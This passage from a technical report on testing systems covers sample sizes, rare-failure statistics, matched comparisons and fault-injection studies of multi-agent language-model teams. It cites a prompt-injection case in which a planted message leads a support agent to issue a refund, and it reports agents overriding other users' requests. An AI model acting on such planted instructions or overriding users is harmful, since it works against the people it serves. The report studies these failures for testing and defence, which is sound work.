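| 100 missions, once each | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 100 missions, 10 times each | 1,000 | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 missions, once each | 1,000 | 1.3 points |

Repeating a mission averages out the variation from seeds and calls, but not from the choice of missions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) similarly separates "prediction noise", which comes from repeated answers by a language model, from "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, so repeats helped more there than they do for this drone. A small pilot study can show which kind of noise is larger.

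Repeated runs matter even when a model's settings should make it deterministic. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results from coding agents run ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). On one task, two runs were identical for 93 tokens and then diverged in phrasing. One then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

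Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of the full benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These run counts account only for prediction noise. That many runs can show that one agent is better on the benchmark's 500 tasks, but not that it would be better on another 500.

### Showing that a failure is rare

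The drone may propose an unsafe drop site in at most 1 mission in 1,000. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no unsafe proposal in n independent missions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team needs enough missions that a drone exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of a perfect record:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

After 2,995 missions without an unsafe proposal, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of unsafe proposals is below 1 in 1,000. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n, where n is the number of missions. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for drug trials in which nobody suffered a given side effect, but adds that reviewers must ask how thoroughly the trial looked for it. Similarly, the drone's perfect record is evidence of safety only if the tester knows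 which ground was really unsafe.

Longer runs can reduce the number of runs needed if the risk of failure stays constant and each added period is a fresh trial. *Sample size required for no failures*, a manual page for the Python library reliability, has the same figure of 2,995 in an example about lamps. Testing each lamp for three lifetimes instead of one reduces the number of lamps to 999. A drone mission three times as long over one valley in one fog bank does not count as three fresh trials, because the terrain and fog stay the same.

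The test is also likely to fail some drones that are safer than required. A drone that makes an unsafe proposal in 1 of every 3,000 missions on average, a third of the permitted rate, has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 2,995 missions without one.

A single failure changes the conclusion. The observed rate would be 1 in 2,995, which is still below the limit, but the upper confidence limit would rise to about 1.6 in 1,000. A plan that allows one failure from the start needs enough missions that a drone at the limit would rarely have zero or one:

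0.999ⁿ + n × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05, so n = 4,742

For one failure in 2,995 missions, the usual textbook interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from −0.3 to 0.99 failures per 1,000 missions. It includes impossible negative rates, and using it would wrongly pass the drone. The statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, describes exact binomial limits for such small counts.

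For much rarer failures, ordinary testing is impractical. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

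### Testing rare conditions more often

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need methods other than test-driving. One is importance sampling, also called weighted sampling, which was applied earlier to missions with both fog and late messages.

Suppose the drone works in a region where fog affects 1 per cent of missions, and it proposes an unsafe site in 2 per cent of foggy ones. Fog then causes 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.2 unsafe proposals per 1,000 missions. Flying only in fog and weighting the results gives a far more precise estimate of this figure than flying ordinary missions:

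| Test | Expected failures in fog | 95% interval for fog's contribution, per 1,000 missions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary missions | 2 | 0.02 to 0.7 |
| 5,000 foggy missions | 100 | 0.16 to 0.24 |

The team would need about 500,000 ordinary missions to see 100 failures in fog. But foggy missions provide no information about clear weather, so the team must test that separately and combine the two:

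overall rate = 0.99 × rate in clear air + 0.01 × rate in fog

If the assumed frequency of fog is wrong, its estimated contribution is wrong in the same proportion. If fog affects 5 per cent of missions rather than 1 per cent, its contribution is 1 per 1,000, which equals the whole limit. Running more foggy missions cannot correct an error in fog's assumed frequency. Suppose the team took its 1 per cent from weather records with 3 foggy days in 300. The true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 per cent, which would put fog's contribution between 0.04 and 0.58 per 1,000. That uncertainty is far larger than the uncertainty remaining after the 5,000 test missions, so the team would gain more from better weather data than from more simulation.

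The frequency must also describe the same kind of fog as the test. If the simulator sets visibility to 60 metres but the weather station records fog whenever visibility is below a kilometre, the weight will be too large.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose the current drone completes 80 per cent of its missions and the team hopes that a new planner will raise this to 85 per cent. The team wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. It also wants a two-sided 5 per cent test, which reports a difference in either direction only 5 per cent of the time when none exists. If each version flies its own set of missions, the calculation is

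runs per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 900

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent test and the 0.84 from the power. The total is about 1,800 runs.

Matched runs need far fewer. Both versions fly the same missions with the same weather, gusts and missing people, so a hard mission is hard for both. The results might look like this:

| | New planner succeeds | New planner fails |
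|---|---|---|
| Old planner succeeds | 78% | 2% |
| Old planner fails | 7% | 13% |

Missions in which both succeed or both fail don't show which planner is better. The versions disagree in 9 per cent of pairs, and the number needed is

pairs = (1.96 × √0.09 + 0.84 × √(0.09 − 0.05²))² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 280

That is 560 runs instead of 1,800. The team should expect about 25 disagreements, some 20 of them in favour of the new planner.

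Matching reduces the number of runs needed only if the two versions tend to fail the same missions. If their results were unrelated, they would disagree in 29 per cent of pairs, and the team would need about 900 pairs, as many as without matching. For a typical pair of language models on a set of 164 programming tasks, Wang estimates that matching lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and that averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

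### When matching fails

The two versions can face different gusts even with the same seed, because most simulators take random numbers in order from one list. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated epidemic and a vaccine that has no effect. Checking whether the vaccine works uses one extra number for each vaccinated person, so every later event gets a different number, and the epidemic diverges from the one simulated without the vaccine. If the new planner uses one extra random number, the drone's later gusts will change in the same way.

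They fix this by calculating each random number from the seed and the identity of the event, such as "gust at minute 7", so that the order of events no longer matters. The drone's team can check its simulator by running a dummy version that draws an extra number and ignores it. If that version's missions differ from the original's, the matching has failed. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) report in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* that good matching cut the number of simulations needed more than tenfold for some applications.

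In field trials, testers can't reproduce a gust of wind, so they can match only the route and time of day across runs. Some commercial language models don't let testers set a random seed, so they can match the tasks but not the model's random choices.

### A noise study of agent teams

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, measured how much two equivalent agent systems can differ by chance. They had set out to test two ways for agents to share records of failed attempts. In the "pull" design, an agent receives a summary of earlier failures before it starts. In the "intercept" design, the software adds a warning when an agent repeats a failed action. In a third system, agents shared no records. All three systems used Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 customer-service tasks, with two attempts at each.

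On the first attempt, no failures had been recorded, so neither design could help and the three systems should have performed alike. But pull succeeded where intercept failed on 27 tasks, and the reverse happened on 9. This 18-point gap was statistically significant (p = 0.012), even after correcting for three comparisons. When Kaliyev and Maryanskyy repeated the whole experiment, intercept led by 3 points. The first result could be due to chance, or something may have affected many tasks in one session, in which case the 100 tasks were not fully independent.

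Intercept and the system that shared nothing sent equivalent requests to the model, so they gave the cleanest comparison. The gap between them was 10 points in one experiment and zero in the other, or 5 points overall, with a confidence interval from −2 to 12. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy took the upper end, 12 points, as the noise limit and found that seven of ten published gains from agent-coordination designs were smaller.

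Kaliyev and Maryanskyy describe seven of ten designs as having gains below their 12-point limit, but the ten gains come from eight papers, two of which appear twice. One design, Reflexion, gained 11 points on one benchmark and 22 on another. The papers also used other models, tasks and measures, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call the comparison illustrative. The noise differed even in their own smaller tests, with no gap on airline tasks and gaps of up to 20 points with another model. More importantly, the 12-point limit reflects the size of their experiment. A study with thousands of tasks could reliably detect a gain of 3 points. The comparison is therefore a reason to try to reproduce the seven results, but it isn't evidence that they are false.

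The study also shows that matching can save relatively few runs with language models. The two equivalent systems disagreed on 32 of the 100 tasks in the first experiment. At that rate, detecting a 5-point gain from a 50 per cent baseline takes about 1,000 matched tasks, compared with 1,565 tasks per system without matching.

### What to fix before testing

The team should write down its stopping rule before the first run. Suppose it plans 2,995 missions, sees one failure and decides to continue to 4,742, where one failure is acceptable. A drone whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent. Further extensions would raise it again. A team that wants the option of continuing needs stricter pass criteria at each stage.

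Sometimes a team has good reason to depart from its rule for adding runs. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) tested teams of coding agents with ten runs per configuration and a rule for extending to twenty when the results were too imprecise. The rule flagged 93 configurations, but the researchers extended none of them because their main comparisons combined many configurations. They recorded the decision at the time, so readers can judge it. They also measured drift between test sessions, which is a reason to alternate two versions within each session instead of testing them in different weeks.

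The team also needs a rule for excluding runs. In a pilot, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy found that the standard test software corrupted at least 30 per cent of runs without reporting an error, so they wrote a replacement. When the drone's simulator crashes, the team may exclude the run only if the log shows that the drone did not cause the crash. Otherwise the run counts as a failure. Someone who doesn't know which version was flying should make that judgement.

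The plan should also name one main outcome, such as mission success in fog, and state how many comparisons the team will make. If the team compares two equally good drones on four limits under each of eight disruptions, it makes 32 comparisons. If it tests each at the 5 per cent level, it should expect one or two false differences. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons, but requires more runs. With four comparisons, detecting a rise from 80 to 85 per cent takes about 1,280 runs per version instead of 900. The correction is necessary when a difference on any one measure would count as success, but not when the drone must pass all four limits, because a drone that breaks one limit would still have to pass the test for that limit.

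## What fault tests on systems of language models have found

Two large experiments on teams of language-model agents ranked linear, flat and hierarchical teams in conflicting orders. Hierarchical teams coped best with faults in one experiment and had the lowest success rate in the other. The reason for the difference matters because an assessor who relied on either ranking could choose a poor topology.

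### One faulty agent

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested six systems, two for each of three topologies (linear, flat and hierarchical). Messages travel one way along a chain in the linear systems and in both directions between agents in the flat ones. The hierarchical systems combine the two patterns, with a judge or evaluator above agents that work on the same problem. The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate and 80 pairs of answers to compare, all scored from 0 to 100.

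The researchers used two methods to make one agent faulty at a time without telling the others. The first rewrites the agent's role so that it still does its job but adds errors that are hard to notice. The second alters the agent's messages, by default adding errors to a fifth of the lines or sentences in each one. Altering messages lets the tester control the number and type of errors, whereas an agent with a rewritten role sometimes makes none.

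Scores fell by an average of 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones. The order was the same with both methods and both models tested. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical systems to the judge, which sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the programmer, and no other agent wrote an alternative version of the code.

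The study's design may exaggerate the gaps between topologies. Errors did the most harm in programming, where scores fell by 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 in arithmetic, 5.4 in comparing answers and 4.7 in translation. One of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones were tested only on programming, while both hierarchical systems were tested on all four tasks. Programming may therefore count for more in the linear and flat averages. With only two systems per topology, differences in prompts and roles could also explain part of the result.

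The faulty agent was never the judge, so the hierarchical result does not show what happens when the agent at the top is faulty. The researchers did test faulty senior agents in two other systems. In MetaGPT, a linear system, the programming score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. In Camel, a flat system, it was 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent following them was. These differences amount to only seven or eight problems out of 164, but in both systems the score was lower when the senior agent was faulty.

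The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which date from 2022 and 2024, so the sizes of these drops are out of date. But upgrading every model in a team may still make a faulty agent more harmful. Rewriting an agent's role lowered scores by 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 and by 18.2 with GPT-4o, apparently because the better model followed its harmful instructions more closely.

### Why injected errors sometimes helped

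Some scores rose after the researchers added errors. In one run, they inserted a mistake into a program for calculating Fibonacci numbers that already contained one. A second agent noticed the inserted mistake and asked for a correction, and the rewrite removed both mistakes. Debates between agents based on the same model can also get stuck in a loop, which a glaring error may break.

The largest gain was 12.1 per cent, for a debate system using GPT-3.5 to compare answers. With GPT-4o, the largest was 4.2 per cent, or at most about seven programming problems. Chance could explain some of these gains, but other results also suggest that obvious errors are easier to correct. Three of the six systems did better when the share of spoiled lines in a message rose from 40 to 60 per cent. Errors in a program's meaning did more harm than errors in its syntax. All six systems accepted faulty code if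 a comment beside it claimed the bug had been fixed.

A tester who injects only obvious errors will therefore overestimate a team's resilience.

### Lost and damaged messages

Zhou and colleagues disrupted the messages between agents without changing the agents themselves. They did more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, which covered online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B.

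In the sequential topology, a planner instructs a worker, a verifier checks the worker's evidence, and a final agent decides. The flat topology keeps this chain and adds a direct branch from the worker to the final agent. In the hierarchical topology, a supervisor delegates the task to one worker and checks the result.

The researchers injected faults at three points: the request for an action, the observation a tool or website returns, and the evidence handoff, where the worker passes its results to the agent that checks them or decides. Their main comparison used six faults. One was a lost request, and the other five were handoff messages that were lost, late, incomplete, altered or out of date.

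Flat teams succeeded in 53.0 per cent of the runs with faults, compared with 3.3 per cent for sequential teams and 3.2 per cent for hierarchical ones. Nearly all of this advantage came from faults in the handoff. When the handoff message was lost, the flat teams' success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the others', but when a request or an observation was lost, the three types of team differed by less than one point. Flat teams have an extra branch that starts after the worker has gathered its evidence, and the test software disrupted only the original route. In a follow-up test that corrupted every route, all 18 flat runs failed.

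The 53.0 per cent therefore depends on where the researchers put the faults. If lost messages were spread equally over the three locations, the flat advantage would average about 22 points instead of 66.

Website administration shows how much the injection point matters. The table gives success rates for DeepSeek after one kind of message was lost, counting only tasks that the system completed without a fault:

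| Topology | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence handoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

A lost observation was often harmless because the worker was still browsing and could look again. Of 110 sequential and hierarchical runs that lost an observation, 82 later obtained another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs that did not obtain another table failed. The worker had finished browsing by the time of the handoff, so only the flat teams then had another way to get the evidence. On the forum, software and office tasks, where the worker did not look again, every run that lost a request or an observation failed.

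### Silent failures and the choice of model

Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records (about two thirds of all failures), 20.7 per cent were silent. Lost or late evidence at the handoff never caused a silent failure, but 76.2 per cent of the failures caused by incomplete messages were silent.

In one example, the verifier accepted a message that arrived without three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but Zhou and colleagues counted the run as a failure because the evidence did not support the answer. A user who cares only about whether the answer is correct would count fewer failures.

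The extra branch in flat teams did little to prevent silent failures, which occurred in 17.6 per cent of sequential runs and 16.6 per cent of flat ones. Because flat teams failed less often overall, silent failures made up about half of their failures, compared with less than a fifth for sequential teams. Monitoring a flat team only for alarms would therefore miss about half of its failures.

Changing the topology also turned more failures into successes than changing the model did. In 1,408 matched cases, switching to the flat topology did so for 19.3 to 27.0 per cent of failures, and switching to another model for only 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. This makes sense, since a model cannot use evidence it does not receive. The choice of model mattered more in the flat topology, where the evidence did arrive. Among runs that would have succeeded without a fault, the share that failed there ranged from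 36.8 to 61.6 per cent depending on the model, compared with about 97 per cent for every model in the other two topologies.

The comparison favours topology because most of the faults occurred where the flat teams had a spare route. It also covers only three models, none of them among the strongest available in 2026.

### Why the two rankings differ

The two experiments use similar names for different systems:

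| | Huang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | One agent produces wrong content | A message is lost, late, incomplete, altered or out of date |
| Linear or sequential | One-way chain | One-way chain |
| Flat | Agents talk in both directions | One-way chain with a second route for evidence |
| Hierarchical | Several agents answer, and a judge or evaluator compares | One supervisor and one worker |
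| Tasks | Programming, arithmetic, translation, comparing answers | Web tasks, software repair, office work |
| Models | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | DeepSeek V4 Flash, two Qwen models |
| Measure | Points lost compared with normal runs | Share of faulty runs that succeed |

The hierarchical teams had a second source for the answer in the earlier experiment, but in the later one they depended on a single worker and a single route, and only the flat teams had a backup. In both experiments, the type of team with a backup came first and the one-way chain did badly.

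The spares protect against different faults. A second copy of the worker's evidence helps if a message is lost, but if the worker is wrong, both copies are wrong. A second worker can help in either case, as long as it doesn't make the same mistake. In the search drone, sending the detector's message over two links would protect the planner if one link broke, but not if the detector marked a boulder as a person.

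Both experiments suggest that a team copes better when the deciding agent can get what it needs from a source the fault has not reached. Only Zhou and colleagues isolated this effect, by comparing matched runs with and without the extra branch. Neither experiment shows whether hierarchical or flat teams are more resilient in general. An assessor should use the dependency map to trace where the deciding agent's information comes from, whatever the topology is called.

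### Broken tools and larger models

Agents also depend on tools, such as weather services or databases, which can fail. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested single agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. A single agent is not a multi-model system, but agents in a team use the same kind of connection.

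To choose realistic faults, the researchers sorted 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public software projects by type of failure and how long it lasted, then picked faults at random in those proportions. About 71 per cent of the selected faults are explicit error messages, 19 per cent are wrong or malformed results, and 10 per cent are delays and missing replies. Permanent faults make up 91 per cent, probably a larger share than in daily service, because people seldom report a fault that disappears by itself.

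The experiment had 1,350 runs: 25 tasks, two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model (20 and 120 billion parameters), three software frameworks, three test conditions and three repeats. In one condition the connection had no test software, in another the software was on but injected no faults, and in the third it injected faults. A language model graded the results. The average score for task completion fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them.

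By contrast, the agents in Gupta's ReliabilityBench succeeded in more than nine runs in ten when their tools failed at random. The two studies used different tasks and scoring, and their faults also differed in how long they lasted. An agent can repeat a call that fails once, but if a tool stays broken, the agent has to find another source or report that it cannot finish. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that Iannillo and colleagues delivered were temporary or intermittent, so the low score in their study is weak evidence of how agents handle brief outages.

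The larger model showed no clear advantage. When faults were present, it finished 91.1 per cent of its runs, compared with 95.6 per cent for the smaller one, though its finished answers scored slightly higher (3.68 against 3.26). The gap in completion was about half as large without faults. Nearly all of the unfinished runs hit a 50-minute time limit, and both models ran on consumer computers, so the larger model may have been too slow.

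The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is a stronger claim than these results support. The researchers estimated the share of its normal score that each model kept under faults. The difference between the larger and smaller models was close to zero, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 39 percentage points worse for the larger model to 37 points better, so the experiment could have missed a substantial benefit from scale. A better model also has little chance to show a benefit when faults are permanent.

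The choice of framework may matter more. Agents built with LangChain lost less of their score than agents built with the other two frameworks, but the evidence is weak. One of the two differences barely reached statistical significance, and the other did not. Agents built with one of the other frameworks also received 8.6 faults per run on average, compared with 2.3 for LangChain, because they called tools more often, so the extra faults could explain part of their larger loss.

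Some high scores were misleading. In one run, an agent converted units from memory instead of using the conversion tool, and the grader gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Relying on memory is harmless when converting miles to kilometres, but not when reporting a drone's current position. The log should record the source of each fact in an answer.

### How one false statement spreads

A fault test can also follow a single error from agent to agent. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the instructions of the first agent in each of six systems. They counted an agent as affected if it repeated the notice or relied on it, but not if it rejected the notice.

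In five of the six systems, the notice eventually affected every agent, even in some teams with a reviewer. It moved down chains one agent at a time. In systems with a central agent, it reached nearly every other agent as soon as the central one accepted it. Where agents broadcast to one another, it spread within three rounds of messages.

These figures are probably close to a worst case, because the false notice was part of an agent's own instructions, which agents are built to follow. In a separate test, a bare false claim inserted through ordinary messages or documents reached the final product in fewer than 12 per cent of runs in most settings. The share of affected agents is also not a failure rate, since 1,457 runs in the experiment on lost messages succeeded even though the fault had changed something downstream.

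In the two systems with a central agent, an error that began with that agent affected all agents. An error that began with an ordinary worker affected 9.7 per cent of agents in one system and 15.9 per cent in the other. These results fill a gap left by Huang and colleagues, whose hierarchical teams never had a faulty judge. A central agent can stop a subordinate's error, but it also spreads its own, so a fair test of a hierarchical team needs faults in both the central agent and its subordinates.

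Xie and colleagues also model the spread mathematically. Let β be the probability that an agent accepts the error from one affected neighbour in one round. If k neighbours are affected, the probability that it accepts the error from at least one of them is

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

For teams in which agents broadcast to one another, the fitted value of β was 0.37, so an agent has a 37 per cent chance of accepting an error if one neighbour is affected and a 75 per cent chance if three are. The formula treats three messages as three separate attempts to persuade, even if they all repeat one original mistake. The probability that an affected agent drops the error in a given round, δ, was between 0 and 0.025 in all the fitted models, so agents hardly ever corrected themselves.

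According to the model, a small error grows at first if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ, the spectral radius, measures how strongly the links feed back on one another. In a team of five where everyone messages everyone else, ρ is 4 and βρ is 1.48, far above δ. A one-way chain has no feedback, so ρ is zero and the rule predicts no growth. An error can still reach every agent in such a chain, and in the fitted chain it reached 92 per cent of them, so an assessor can use the rule to find risky loops but not to declare a chain safe.

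The evidence that late correction is harder is less convincing. When the researchers intervened at step 2, an average of 1.0 rounds before the intervention contained the error, compared with 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This count would tend to rise with later interventions even if correction were equally easy at every step. A better test would count the rounds needed to remove the error after the intervention.

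### Failures that nobody injected

Fault injection shows how a team responds to a chosen fault, but not which failures arise by themselves. For that, an assessor can classify the logs of ordinary runs. The best-known scheme is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley. It has 14 failure modes in three groups. The table shows nine of them, with their shares of recorded failures:

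| Group | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating a step | 15.7% |
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information | 0.8% |
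| Checking | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| Checking | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| Checking | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) presents these shares as results for its own agents, but they match MAST's published figures, so they probably come from the Berkeley team's logs.

Ignored and withheld information together account for less than 3 per cent of failures in the taxonomy, although losing information was very damaging in the message tests. The results are compatible because the taxonomy counts what went wrong in ordinary runs, where the network presumably worked, while the message tests measure the harm done once a message is lost. An assessor needs to know both how often a failure occurs and how much harm it does. The taxonomy's percentages, like the shares in Paul and Nandy's incident catalogue, are not probabilities of failure.

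Failure modes vary with the kind of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST is based on systems whose agents share a workspace and a coordinator. When agents belong to different owners and keep their own records, three of the modes do not arise, including repeated steps, the most common one in the table. New modes also appear, such as an agent never discovering that another has a skill it needs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found another case that fits no single mode well, in which forecasting agents settled on a middle value. Testers should therefore keep an "other" category and review the failures placed in it.

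Logs can also show which errors tend to follow others. In the agent debates that *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined, agents agreed too early in 70.7 per cent of cases after ignoring a tool's result. This was only 1.37 times the rate in comparable debates, where agents agreed too early about half the time. Ignored tool results followed early agreement in just 11.6 per cent of cases, but this was 2.79 times the usual rate. Neither figure proves that one error causes the other, since a hard question could produce both. Injecting one of the errors and watching for the other would test this more directly.

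### Evidence from current frontier models

Recent reports on the strongest models mostly concern coordination rather than injected faults. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of Anthropic's model reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The main lesson for resilience comes from smaller runs in which 100 agents shared one machine. More than half of these runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Better models would not remove this common cause of failure, which the larger team avoided by giving each agent its own virtual machine.

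The success also depended on a proof checker, which rejects an invalid step however many agents accept it. Most teams have no such checker. No program can certify every sentence in a report on a flood or a summary of customer complaints, for example, so the proof shows little about how teams doing such work would cope with a plausible error.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents worked well together when one could treat another as a tool with clear inputs and outputs. They had more trouble with peers that had their own goals and no clear rank. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the same research, adds that when evidence was divided among several agents, the group chose the best option at most about 85 per cent of the time, less often than a single agent with all the evidence. Making agents more sceptical suppressed correct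 objections, while making them more open left them easier to manipulate. A test that injects only false messages would favour sceptical agents without revealing that they suppress correct objections, so testers should also include true messages that contradict the group.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where people shared a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group meal. In all four, the group did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests. These problems arose without any injected fault, so they would also show up in the control runs of a fault test.

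## Finding the weak point and testing a remedy

After a failed mission, the team needs to know which part of the system to change. The log records what every part did, but not which actions affected the outcome. To find out, the team can change one action and run the mission again.

### From a failed run to a cause

The team first runs the same mission without the disruption, keeping the weather and random events the same wherever the disruption allows. It then compares the two logs to find the first harmful difference. Many differences are harmless. In fog, for example, the drone slows down as planned, which changes the timing of nearly every later event. With language models, even undisturbed runs differ by chance, so the team needs several undisturbed runs to see what the disruption changed.

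Next, the team restores the system to the moment before the suspected error, replaces that one output with a correct one, and lets the mission continue. If the mission now succeeds, the failure probably depended on that error. A simulator can supply the correct output because its data include where the people are and which ground is firm. The replacement should keep the original output's format, delay and confidence scores. Otherwise, the team might attribute a gain to better accuracy when it came from a faster answer.

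The rerun needs a control, because a system may succeed at a second attempt by luck. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether AI models could diagnose agents that had failed at office tasks for a simulated online shop, such as refunds and product recalls. For each failed run, a model chose one step and proposed a different action. The researchers continued the run five times with the new action and five times with the original one, and scored the difference in success rates. Over 62 failures, the best of 13 models scored 51.3 percentage points, though the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. For five of the failures, no model found a repair.

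The rerun should also use the same models as the deployed system. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) cites a comparison in which a stronger model judged whether each step had helped or hurt a weaker agent. The stronger model's judgements matched the agent's results only 66 to 72 per cent of the time.

### Why the first visible error may not be the cause

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund is the first visible error, but it results from the decision one step earlier. Similarly, when the drone proposes a drop into a bog, the planner may have correctly applied its rules to an outdated terrain label.

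Shah's method has the agent repeat a step and everything after it many times, to see how often the outcome changes. An irrelevant early step can seem important because repeating it also repeats the later decision that mattered. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. This step is the last chance to prevent the failure, so it is a good place for a safeguard, but the error may have begun earlier. Shah checked the method's accuracy only on small artificial examples with known causes.

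Assuming without a test that the last step caused a failure is a poor way to diagnose it. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that this guess is right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on existing diagnosis benchmarks, which score answers against human or model labels. But when they forced a strong model to intervene at the last step, its repair score fell by 17.1 points.

### Diagnosis from logs alone

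Reruns are expensive, so a team may prefer to have a language model read the logs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tested this with a benchmark called AgentChaosBench. They injected ten types of fault into five applications, each with three to five agents, and removed all signs of the injection from the logs. The benchmark contains 250 faulty logs and 25 normal ones. The best of five models, DeepSeek-v4-pro, identified the right fault type in 24.8 per cent of the faulty logs, against about 9 per cent for random guessing. The best score was 31 per cent for locating the faulty component and 22 per cent for getting both the type and the component right. None of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

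The models nearly always recognised a tool that returned an error. They almost never recognised a bypassed safety check, because the log recorded the check as passed. They also missed some obvious signs. DeepSeek-v4-pro included an endless loop among its three best guesses in only 2 of 25 cases, although the log listed how often each identical call occurred. A short program could count those calls. The researchers' audit program compared each faulty log with a normal one and found the expected sign for every fault type except delays between agents, though it was set up to look for those signs. A team should therefore use ordinary programs to find delays, repeated calls and oversized outputs, and save models and people for questions of meaning.

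Giving the models a matching normal log helped with some faults. For one model, Qwen3-14B, the share of cases with the right fault among its top three guesses rose by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and 35 for slow tools. The log didn't help with bypassed safety checks, and it made corrupted tool outputs harder to recognise. Recognising these two faults requires information about the safety policy or the correct answer.

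### Dividing the blame in fog

As an illustration, suppose the drone succeeds in 70 per cent of foggy missions. When the team replaces the detector's outputs with correct ones, success rises to 82 per cent. Correcting only the terrain classifier's outputs raises success to 74 per cent, and correcting both models' outputs raises it to 95 per cent.

The separate gains of 12 and 4 points add up to 16, but the joint gain is 25. If a correct output never turns a success into a failure, at least 9 missions in every 100 succeed only when both models are right. The team would miss this if it tested one replacement at a time. The remaining 5 per cent of missions fail even with both models perfect, so the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the planner or the battery.

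The gain from each replacement depends on which one comes first:

| Order of replacement | Gain from detector | Gain from classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Detector first | 82 − 70 = 12 | 95 − 82 = 13 |
| Classifier first | 95 − 74 = 21 | 74 − 70 = 4 |
| Average | 16.5 | 8.5 |

The averages, known as Shapley values, add up to the full 25 points and divide the credit fairly, but they don't show how much to spend on each repair. A team that perfects only the detector gains 12 points, not 16.5. The averages also leave out the cost of each repair and assume that it makes the model perfect, which no real repair does. Halving the detector's errors could bring much less than half the gain. To decide what to buy, the team should test the upgrades available to it, separately and together.

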